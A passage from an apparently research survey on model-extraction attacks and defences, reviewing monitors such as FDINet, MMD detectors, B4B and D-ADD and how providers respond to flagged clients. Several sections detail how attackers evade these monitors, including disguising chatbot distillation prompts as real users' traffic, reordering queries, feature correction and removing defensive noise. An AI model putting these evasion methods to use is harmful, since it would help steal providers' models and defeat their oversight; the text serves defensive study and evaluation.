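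A stronger attacker would reduce the MMD of the whole batch, or aim each query at the embedding of a different real digit. Pal and colleagues did not train a copy on the altered images, so the test also doesn't show how much evasion would have degraded the copy.

### Feature correction against FDINet

FDINet flags queries whose internal features lie far from those of typical training images. Yao and colleagues tested an attacker who has a few training images and a public, pretrained encoder. The attacker pairs each query x with a training image x̂ of the same predicted class and looks for a small change δ that makes their features similar:

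minimise ‖F̂(x + δ) − F̂(x̂)‖²

Here F̂ gives the public encoder's features, which stand in for the target model's. The researchers call this feature correction. The table shows the share of batches that FDINet flagged when attackers used surrogate data.

| Target model | Attack | No correction | Corrected with VGG11 | Corrected with ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Knockoff Nets | 80% | 51% | 32% |
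| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | ActiveThief | 82% | 64% | 43% |
| Skin lesions | Knockoff Nets | 89% | 56% | 64% |
| Skin lesions | ActiveThief | 90% | 76% | 80% |
| Faces | Knockoff Nets | 84% | 87% | 87% |
| Faces | ActiveThief | 97% | 96% | 82% |
| Road signs | Knockoff Nets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Road signs | ActiveThief | 96% | 100% | 100% |

For attacks that altered real images or generated new ones, correction lowered detection by about six percentage points at most.

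The drop for surrogate data, from 80% to 32%, is large, though Yao and colleagues call it slight. If FDINet catches each batch of 50 queries independently, an account lasts about 155 queries on average instead of about 60. Sending 50,000 queries would then take roughly 320 accounts instead of 800. A single account would still have practically no chance of sending them all.

They give no accuracy for copies trained on corrected queries. The correction seems likely to reduce accuracy somewhat, because the attacker has to guess a query's class before choosing a training image to pair it with. When the guess is right, the attacker learns nothing new from the target model's label, but might still learn something from the class probabilities.

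A better attack is probably possible. This one imitates one training image at a time and doesn't use FDINet's classifier, which decides whether to flag a query. An attacker who trained a similar classifier could change each query only as much as necessary. Not every query has to pass, because FDINet allows up to 23 flagged queries in a CIFAR-10 batch.

### Choosing prompts close to benign traffic

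With text, an attacker can choose among many candidate sentences instead of making small changes to pixels, as with images. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* tests this approach against its MMD detector, using a model that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. The original attack, MeaeQ, selects Wikipedia text that suits the task. Liu and colleagues tested two variants, one that penalised selections that raised the MMD and another that favoured text closer to the region the detector accepts as benign.

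| Selection | Windows caught at a 5% share | Windows caught at 10% or more | Copy's accuracy | Copy's agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| MMD penalty | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Close to the benign region | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Guessing between two labels would give about 50% accuracy. The original copy was 26 points better than guessing and the other two were about 17 points better, so the attacker lost about a third of the copy's advantage over guessing.

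The attacker gained little in return. Detection fell from 84% to 70% in one case and 78% in the other. If each rate comes from the study's usual 50 windows, those drops are only seven and three windows, and could be partly due to chance. At a 10% share, the detection rate was still 100%.

It is also odd that the copies got worse, because benign traffic in this test consists of film-review sentences, which are what the copy has to classify. Training on text closer to that traffic might be expected to improve it. The new selection rules may have reduced the variety of the queries or overridden MeaeQ's preference for informative ones, so the loss may come from these two rules rather than from evading detection in general. Liu and colleagues note that stronger attackers could search larger pools of text, paraphrase their prompts, or try to preserve the copy's quality while matching benign traffic.

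### What hiding cost in the chat logs

Khilar measured both sides of the trade-off for several campaigns, starting from the theory of what would be hardest to detect. Suppose a share p of benign queries are useful to the attacker, who wants a larger share c. The mixture closest to benign traffic consists of real users' prompts, with the useful ones drawn more often. Its distance from benign traffic, per query, is

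d(c‖p) = c · ln(c/p) + (1 − c) · ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

Mathematics makes up 1.48% of benign queries and 50% of the attacker's, so the distance is about 1.42. Dividing ln(1/α), or 4.6, by this distance shows that an ideal monitor would need three or four queries.

The student model learned little from real users' mathematics questions. The table shows how much SmolLM2-360M improved on school mathematics problems from 3,000 queries of each kind, and how well hollowed selection, Khilar's most robust detector, detected the campaigns.

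| Campaign | Gain | Share of the full gain | Caught by hollowed selection in later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | 10.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| The same problems, with half padding | 7.6 points | 73% | 50–57% |
| Half real mathematics prompts, half other real prompts | 2.2 points | 21% | 4% |

Choosing only the real prompts most like the test problems didn't help. There were only 972, and a campaign built from them gained 1.1 points.

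Khilar then tried an attacker who writes useful prompts in the style of real users. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rewrote 5,000 mathematics problems after seeing examples of real messages. After two rounds of rewriting the failures, only 395 of the 5,000 passed a classifier trained to tell them from real prompts. Khilar resampled the rewrites to match real prompts as closely as possible, and the resulting campaign evaded every detector. It gained 4.4 points, or 42% of the full gain, the most that any undetected campaign achieved. The resampling drew so heavily on a few good imitations that the campaign was equivalent to only about 151 distinct prompts.

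In another version, each account copied a real user's week of queries and replaced only the mathematics questions with rewrites. This attack gained 3.5 points from 1,891 queries and escaped the detectors that examine queries. A detector that counted accounts asking mostly about mathematics caught it 58% of the time.

These gains are small in absolute terms. The student could solve 14 of the 400 test problems before training, and a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more. The results come from one student model, one benchmark and two training runs. A better prompt writer might narrow the gap considerably, because the limit in this experiment was the supply of prompts that were both useful and convincing.

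Making the queries look natural did not reduce Qwen2.5-0.5B's gains, and neither did padding. The model gained 9.3 points from 100 natural-looking mathematics prompts, about as much as from 100 ordinary training problems. With 900 prompts, it gained slightly more from the natural-looking ones.

An attacker can also hide by rearranging useful queries instead of replacing them. Khilar simulated an attacker who knew the two-scale test and ordered the mathematics problems so that their combined fingerprint stayed close to that of normal traffic. This cut detection from 80% to 31% without padding. Khilar didn't train a student on these queries, but they were still mathematics problems, so they probably lost little of their training value.

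In another arrangement, five accounts sent the most distinctive 30% of the queries. The earlier version of the detector still raised the alarm, but it flagged those five and none of the other 45. Hollowed selection, which ignores how far each account deviates, flagged about half of the 45.

### Whether hiding has to cost something

In other experiments, ordinary queries were more useful for copying a model than unusual ones. In the digit experiment by Dziedzic and colleagues, ordinary images produced a much better copy than the same number of queries from the Jacobian method. Juuti and colleagues likewise found real images more efficient than synthetic ones. An attacker with plenty of real digit images therefore does best by sending those, which are also the least suspicious queries.

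The tests tend to exclude attackers who have many images like the training data. Pal and colleagues, like HODA's designers, assume that attackers have few or none. An attacker who wants to look benign then has to imitate images that are hard to get, and the imitations may well be worse.

The trade-off therefore arises when the attacker lacks queries that are both useful and ordinary, rather than in every case. Such a shortage is more likely with a general chatbot, where the skill the attacker wants may make up only 1% or 2% of normal traffic. With a specialised classifier, nearly all legitimate queries concern the task the attacker wants to copy, so the main obstacle is getting suitable images. Resellers who forward customers' requests also have a supply of ordinary prompts for a chatbot, though not necessarily prompts for the skills they most want to copy.

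### Generators that start from realistic images

Pretrained image generators may give attackers another source of queries. Older data-free attacks begin with an untrained generator, so their first queries look like noise. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) instead uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that already produces realistic pictures. The attack searches the pictures Stable Diffusion can generate for ones on which the target model's predictions are uncertain, then sends a group of slight variations on each.

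The table shows the copy's agreement with a CIFAR-10 classifier that returns class probabilities.

| Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets, public photographs | 41.2% | 62.1% | 83.5% |
| DFME, generator trained from scratch | 33.5% | 70.4% | 87.8% |
| DiMEx | 58.3% | 79.4% | 88.5% |

DiMEx's copies had the highest agreement with the target model at 2,000 and 10,000 queries on all five datasets tested. By 100,000 queries, the advantage had mostly disappeared, and another recent attack, BESA, did better on four of the five. The early lead matters most for evasion because a shorter attack gives a monitor fewer queries to analyze. More realistic queries improved the copy here, although they usually make it worse.

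The evidence that DiMEx evades monitors is thinner. Thesia and Suthar report that its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.9% with no defence to 61.2% with PRADA. They don't define success, so these figures can't be converted into a detection rate. They also didn't test DiMEx against HODA, FDINet or SEAT, which might detect it better than PRADA does. DiMEx searches for images that are hard for the target model to classify, which could distort HODA's histogram, and SEAT could classify its slight variations of an image as near-duplicates.

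Their own defence lowered the success rate to 21.6%. It compares the target model's answer with those of several smaller models, and also checks whether a client's successive queries move in a consistent direction. With h_t for the internal features of query t, the step between two queries is v_t = h_t − h_{t−1}, and the second check averages the cosine similarity of successive steps:

cos(v_t, v_{t+1}) = v_t · v_{t+1} / (‖v_t‖ · ‖v_{t+1}‖)

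Thesia and Suthar expect this average to be near zero for honest clients and positive for attackers. But if an honest client's queries are independent, a step towards an unusual image is usually followed by a step back, and the average is about −0.5. DiMEx's random variations on one picture should give a similar value, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the check worked as well as they report.

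The check also depends on the order of the queries, which an attacker can partly control. Sending the same images in a different order wouldn't change what the copy learns. Thesia and Suthar did not test an attacker who knew about the defence.

### What a fair adaptive test needs

In a fair test, the attacker should try to lower the score that triggers the alarm, which is the MMD of the last 100 queries for VarDetect and the number of flags in a batch for FDINet. The attacker should also be free to combine methods, since a real one could alter some queries, reorder others and add a little padding. Blacklight and PIHA appeared robust until Feng and colleagues built attacks around what those defences measure.

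The tester also has to check that the attack's optimisation works. The score should fall as the search proceeds, and if there is no limit on how much an image can change, the search should eventually find one that passes the monitor. If either doesn't happen, the tester should repair the attack before crediting the monitor. This check would have exposed the problem with the gradient attack on VarDetect.

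The tester should then train a copy on the exact queries that the detector didn't flag, and report the copy's quality alongside the detection rate, using the same false positive rate and query budget as for the original attack. The tester can also compare reshaping with simply padding the original queries until detection falls by the same amount. If padding gives a better copy for the same money, defenders should worry about padding instead.

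The designer should fix the monitor's settings before the final test. Khilar fixed the whole design and wrote down 13 predictions before running it once on the 17 later weeks. Over the full project, 74 of 184 such predictions failed. Only the final run revealed that multi-outlier selection fails against padding. But Khilar aimed the reordering attack at the two-scale test, and hollowed selection has not yet been tested against an attacker who optimises directly against it.

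## What to do with a flagged client

Monitors miss some attackers and flag some honest clients, so the provider has to respond without knowing whether a flagged client is an attacker. Responses that hurt an attacker tend to hurt an honest client too, and an attacker who notices a response learns that the monitor has reacted.

| Response | Cost to an attacker | Cost to a wrongly flagged client | What the client notices |
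|---|---|---|---|
| Block the account | Opening another account | The whole service | The block and its timing |
| Slow the client down or charge more | Time, computing or money | The same, but the answers stay correct | The delay or the price |
| Add noise to the answers | A worse copy, unless the attacker removes the noise | Less accurate answers | Perhaps nothing |
| Return false answers | A useless copy, unless the attacker spots them | Wrong answers without warning | Nothing, unless the client checks |

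### Blocking

Blocking a client immediately stops it from getting more answers. This works best where the attacker can't come back, and PRADA gives the example of a model that runs in isolation for a single client. On a public service, the attacker keeps every answer received before the block and can open another account.

The timing of a block also shows the attacker roughly where the threshold lies. Suppose a monitor blocks accounts at about their 150th query. After losing a few accounts, the attacker can abandon each new one at 100 queries and never raise another alarm. How well blocking works therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to open an account.

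A wrongly blocked client loses all access to the service, and any software that relies on it stops working. But the client at least knows about the block and can appeal.

### Making answers cost more

Dziedzic and colleagues make a client spend computing time on a puzzle before it gets each answer. Their monitor adds up the privacy loss from the client's queries, which depends on how much the teacher models disagree about them. The puzzles get harder as this total moves away from what the provider expects of an honest client.

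The puzzle, called HashCash, comes from a defence against spam and server overload. The server sends the client a string of characters and a number k. The client must find text to add to the string so that the hash of the result begins with k zero bits. The only practical method is to try one text after another, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server checks the solution by computing one hash, then releases the model's answer.

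To set k, the provider uses past honest clients to estimate the total privacy cost it should expect after the same number of queries. With x for the absolute difference between this estimate and the client's actual total, the puzzle should take a time of

time = 1.0075ˣ

This time doubles with every 93 units of difference. The difference is absolute, so a client whose queries are unusually easy also gets harder puzzles.

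The table shows the total time needed to get the answers on one computer.

| Target model | Client | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Honest client | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Digits | Jacobian method | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 91 seconds |
| Digits | Knockoff Nets | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Honest client | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds |
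| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Knockoff Nets | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 23.9 hours |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Data-free attack | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days |

The puzzles increased the honest clients' time by 14% and 23%, well within the doubling that Dziedzic and colleagues consider acceptable. The puzzles multiplied the time for Knockoff Nets by between 160 and 290. The researchers must have capped the difficulty, because the attacker on digits finished 2,725 units above the honest total, and the formula gives about 22 years for that gap if its output is in seconds.

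Even so, a day of computing is a small effort for a valuable model. The Knockoff Nets attacker who spent 24 hours on 30,000 queries got a copy with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the target model. An attacker with several computers could finish sooner by solving many puzzles at once. The MixMatch attacker, who made the best copy of the CIFAR-10 model, had to do about as little computing as the honest client, because the score that sets the puzzles' difficulty barely distinguished the two.

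The simulated honest clients sent images like the training data. An honest client whose images differ, such as a clinic with a new scanner, might have a privacy cost closer to that of Knockoff Nets and wait about as long for answers. This is still gentler than blocking, because the clinic would receive correct answers. A delay of almost three seconds per answer matters little to someone sorting an archive of photographs, but it would make the service useless to a car reading road signs.

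Attackers can tell from the number of zeros how suspicious they look, so they could try to choose queries with a lower privacy cost. Dziedzic and colleagues tested an attacker who picked the images that the copy was most certain about. This lowered the privacy cost but in most cases also made the copy worse. An attacker can also open new accounts, each of which starts with a total privacy cost of zero. The researchers suggest setting the difficulty from each query's own privacy cost, whichever account sends it, but they left this to future work.

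Dubiński and colleagues list money, waiting time and reserved disk space as alternatives to making clients solve puzzles. Waiting wastes less energy than solving puzzles, but one version that Dziedzic and colleagues describe needs processors with special security features to prove that the client's machine stood idle.

### Adding noise to embeddings

B4B, the defence by Dubiński and colleagues for encoders, makes the answers worse as a client explores more of the embedding space. It adds random Gaussian noise to each embedding, with a standard deviation σ that depends on c, the share of buckets the client has filled:

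σ = λ · (exp(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1)

The provider chooses three parameters, α, β and λ. A client should receive noise α when its coverage reaches β, and λ keeps the noise low until then. Dubiński and colleagues set α to 1, β to 0.8 and λ to one millionth.

| Share of buckets filled | Noise σ |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1.0 |

Classifiers trained on the embeddings do no better than guessing once σ reaches about 0.5. Honest clients with one ordinary task stay below 30% coverage, where the noise is negligible.

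An attacker could try to keep coverage low by giving each of several accounts a different part of the space. To prevent this, B4B also transforms the embeddings differently for each account, for example by shuffling the numbers or applying a fixed affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift). An honest client who trains a classifier on the embeddings from one account hardly notices, but an attacker who wants to combine embeddings from several accounts has to send some of the same images through each to learn how the embeddings correspond.

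The table shows the accuracy of classifiers built on the encoder or on an attacker's copy of it.

| Client | Everyday objects, no defence | Everyday objects, B4B | Clothing, no defence | Clothing, B4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | 90.4% | 90.2% | 91.2% | 91.7% |
| Attacker, 50,000 ImageNet photographs | 65.2% | 35.7% | 88.5% | 70.0% |
| Attacker, 100,000 ImageNet photographs | 68.1% | 12.0% | 89.0% | 69.6% |
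| Attacker, 100,000 pictures from the web | 64.9% | 41.0% | 84.5% | 72.9% |

With B4B in place, the attacker's copy got worse as the number of ImageNet queries rose from 50,000 to 100,000, because the later answers were mostly noise. An attacker who noticed this could discard those answers. The defence was much less effective on the easier clothing task, where the copies kept about 70% accuracy.

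Splitting the queries didn't help much. An attacker who split 100,000 queries evenly between two accounts got 39.6% on everyday objects, and one who split the same number among six got 26.6%. Dubiński and colleagues add that ten accounts would leave no usable data, but that is because the test's budget was 100,000 queries. Each account used 10,000 on images shared with the others, so ten would use up the whole budget. An attacker with a larger budget would have queries left.

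Giving every client the same noise would be simpler, but it affects honest clients and attackers alike. When Dubiński and colleagues tried this, both groups lost less than 1% of their accuracy at σ = 0.1 and between 15% and over 40% at σ = 10.

### Recovering the clean embeddings

B4B was tested on the assumption that attackers train directly on the noisy embeddings they receive. The attack in *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cleans the embeddings first. The attacker trains 128 encoders on public data and applies common defences to them, which gives many pairs of altered and clean embeddings. One set of networks learns to recognise the defence from its output, and another learns to turn an altered embedding back into a clean one.

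This can work because real embeddings probably occupy a small part of the space, so a network can learn which clean embedding a noisy one most likely came from. The table shows the accuracy of copies made with Cont-Steal when the provider adds Gaussian noise. Cont-Steal is the most recent of the three attacks they tried to improve.

| Data | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 91.3% | 99.4% |
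| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| House numbers | 62.7% | 71.5% |

Recovery gave the largest gain with an older attack on digits, raising the copy's accuracy from 71.2% to 95.9% when the provider both rounded the embeddings and added noise. It also helped when the attacker hadn't prepared for the provider's defence. After training only on other kinds of alteration, it raised Cont-Steal's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.9% to 70.5% when the provider added noise.

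Ren and colleagues didn't test B4B, whose noise level changes over time and whose transformations differ between accounts. The changing noise level may make the noise harder to remove. But sending the same image again fills no new bucket, so if the provider draws fresh noise each time, an attacker can average the returned embeddings without raising the noise level. Averaging 25 embeddings would reduce a σ of 0.5 to 0.1. The provider can prevent this by always returning the same noisy embedding for the same image.

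The transformations may also fail. One encoder in the B4B tests produces embeddings of 2,048 numbers. Without noise, an attacker could send 2,049 suitable images through two accounts and work out the exact affine transformation between the two sets of embeddings. *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that gets past the coverage estimate, the noise and the transformations, and produces a copy that performs almost as well as the original encoder. B4B's published figures therefore probably overstate how well it would work against an attacker who has studied it.

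### False answers

A provider can also mislead the attacker. The PRADA paper suggests returning the second or third most likely class after an alarm. An attacker probing the decision boundary might then think a query had crossed it, and train the copy to put the boundary in the wrong place.

A wrong answer can still contain information about the right one. If the target model's second choice for a handwritten 4 is usually 9, the false label shows which digits the model treats as similar. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) found this problem in an earlier defence that shifts the class probabilities in every answer. Even when the shifts were large enough to make all the target model's own labels wrong, copies of a digit model and a flower model were still close to 50% accurate.

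Their own defence, adaptive misinformation, uses a second network that learns to give the correct class a low probability. With f(x) for the target model's answer and g(x) for the second network's, the client receives

(1 − a) · f(x) + a · g(x), where a = 1 / (1 + exp(1000 · (p − τ)))

Here p is the target model's confidence in its most likely class and τ is a threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes the formula work almost like a switch. If τ is 0.90, a query with 0.91 confidence gets almost exactly the true answer and one with 0.89 gets almost exactly the false one. The provider also trains the target model to be unsure about unrelated pictures, so that surrogate photographs fall below the threshold.

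This defence judges each query separately, so an honest client gets a false answer to an occasional difficult image instead of losing the service. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that it lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40% and reduced accuracy for honest clients by less than 0.5%. At one setting, the copy's accuracy on flower images was 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under the earlier defence, but the target model's accuracy dropped from 98.2% to about 91%.

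Attackers might recognise the false answers by their confidence and discard them. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that the provider can adjust the probabilities so that true and false answers look equally confident. An attacker who still told them apart would need many more queries, because few would get true answers. The defence did less well in later tests. According to *D-ADD*, it reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy of a CIFAR-10 model only from 87.1% to 77.2%, and had no benefit on CIFAR-100.

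### Random labels for a whole account

D-ADD, the defence that gives the paper its name, decides whether to mislead a client from the score described earlier, the average of the class distances d_c weighted by the client's queries in each class. Each distance compares the features of the account's recent queries, a, with those of the training images, r:

d_c = ‖μ_r − μ_a‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_r Σ_a)^½)

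The vectors μ are the average features and the matrices Σ describe how the features vary together. The trace, tr, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Suppose the training cats have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the client's 12 supposed cats have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance for cats is 3² + 0.5² = 9.25. If the client's other four queries are dogs at a distance of 0.25, the score is 12/16 × 9.25 + 4/16 × 0.25, or 7.0.

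While the score exceeds the threshold, the client gets random labels. The client gets true labels again if later queries bring the score back down. A new account's history starts filled with training images so that its first few queries don't trigger a false alarm.

This works even when the provider returns only labels. Many defences that alter probabilities leave the most likely class unchanged, and an attacker can undo them by keeping only that class. The table shows results for DFMS, a data-free attack that needs only labels.

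| Target model | Its accuracy, no defence | Its accuracy with D-ADD | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy with D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 12.7% |
| Clothing | 90.5% | 90.5% | 73.8% | 11.0% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.0% | 10.2% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 74.5% | 74.2% | 68.7% | 2.9% |
| Flowers | 88.8% | 88.8% | 67.1% | 5.6% |

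All the copies of defended models are about as accurate as random guessing. According to the paper's text, honest clients lose less than 0.1% accuracy at worst, but its results show losses of 0.28 percentage points on digits and 0.37 on CIFAR-100.

Some honest clients may lose far more than these small averages. On a real service, an average loss of 0.37 points could mean that one client in 200 receives only random labels. The average loss would also be larger if honest clients' images differed from the training data. At the 5% false positive rate used in the detection tests, honest clients of the CIFAR-10 model would lose about four points on average.

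*D-ADD* also tests an attacker who mixes real CIFAR-10 images into a stream of surrogate photographs. A copy trained on a mixture with 5,000 real images reached 27.5% accuracy, while one trained on the same 5,000 images alone, with true answers, reached 70.5%. *D-ADD* counts this as a success because the surrogate photographs no longer help the attacker. But an attacker who has those real images can leave the photographs out, and the defense is then unlikely to flag the queries.

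An attacker can detect random labels by including a few images whose correct labels they already know. If the provider draws a new random label each time, sending the same image twice may be enough. Once the attacker knows the answers are false, they learn as much about the threshold as they would from being blocked.

### Where false answers are unacceptable

Honest clients seldom check for false answers because they have no reason to expect them. A clinic that sends eye photographs to a grading service would treat a random label as a diagnosis, and a patient, who isn't the provider's client, might go home without needed treatment. A single false answer in road-sign recognition could also injure someone.

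In such uses, the provider should openly refuse or delay answers. This gives up the secrecy that makes false answers attractive and helps an attacker locate the threshold, but it also lets a doctor know to find another opinion. Noise is also risky if the client can't tell how much there is, because they may then rely on a wrong answer.

False answers are easier to justify where mistakes do little harm and clients can correct them, as in a service that suggests tags for holiday photographs. Even there, honest customers may be paying for answers that the provider has deliberately made wrong.

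### Refusals that expose other clients

A response can also harm clients whom the monitor never flagged. Blacklight, the defence against adversarial examples, checks each query against a single log of all clients' queries. Anyone with a particular image can upload it and learn from a refusal that someone else has probably sent it before.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, tested this on Blacklight. They sent it 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as ordinary clients' queries, then used its refusals to distinguish those images from 1,000 others. They identified all 1,000 with no false positives. The same method could reveal whether someone had searched for a particular photograph on a face-recognition service. The attacker must already have the image and gets only one try, because the test query is also logged.

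In 2023, extraction monitors kept a separate record for each client, so they didn't have this leak. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that monitors would have a similar leak if providers used a log shared across clients to catch attackers with many accounts. The size of the leak would depend on how the provider responds. Refusing instantly because of one matching query reveals a great deal. A weekly test over many accounts, followed by a private review, should reveal much less, because one query hardly changes the score and the sender sees no immediate reaction.

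The provider could also refuse a query only after a random number of similar ones. Debenedetti and colleagues mention this option but did not test it. An attacker would learn less from a single refusal but could send more near-duplicates.

### Responding in stages

A provider can start with responses that do little harm to honest clients and keep the harsh ones for stronger evidence. In the earlier example, where 20 of 320 alarms were right, blocking every flagged account would cut off 15 honest clients for each attacker. That makes sense only if an attacker left alone would do more than 15 times as much damage as a wrongful block.

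The mildest response is to keep a fuller log of the flagged client's queries and change nothing else. The client can't see this change, so an attacker can't use it to work out what score triggers a flag. If the score stays high, an employee can check things the monitor doesn't measure, such as who pays for the account and whether the customer has described a project that fits the queries. An attacker can keep collecting answers meanwhile, so a month-long review may come too late.

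A daily limit reduces that loss. If the provider allows a flagged account 500 queries a day, an attacker who needs 50,000 answers has to wait 100 days or use more accounts, while an honest client who sends 200 a day is unaffected. Ren and colleagues recommend combining per-user limits with anomaly detection and stronger identity checks, which also make extra accounts harder to get.

The provider can next give less detailed answers, such as only the label instead of all the class probabilities. These answers are still correct, so this is acceptable even for services that can't give false answers, as long as the client doesn't rely on the probabilities. It won't stop a determined attacker, because labels alone are enough to train a copy, as Kariyappa and Qureshi note. Adding noise or returning false labels is harsher, and a medical service should do neither.

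The last step is to block the client, if the review supports the alarm. If the employee has found several accounts in the same campaign, the provider can block them all on the same day. The attacker then can't compare blocked accounts with active ones, and so learns less about which queries caused the alarm.
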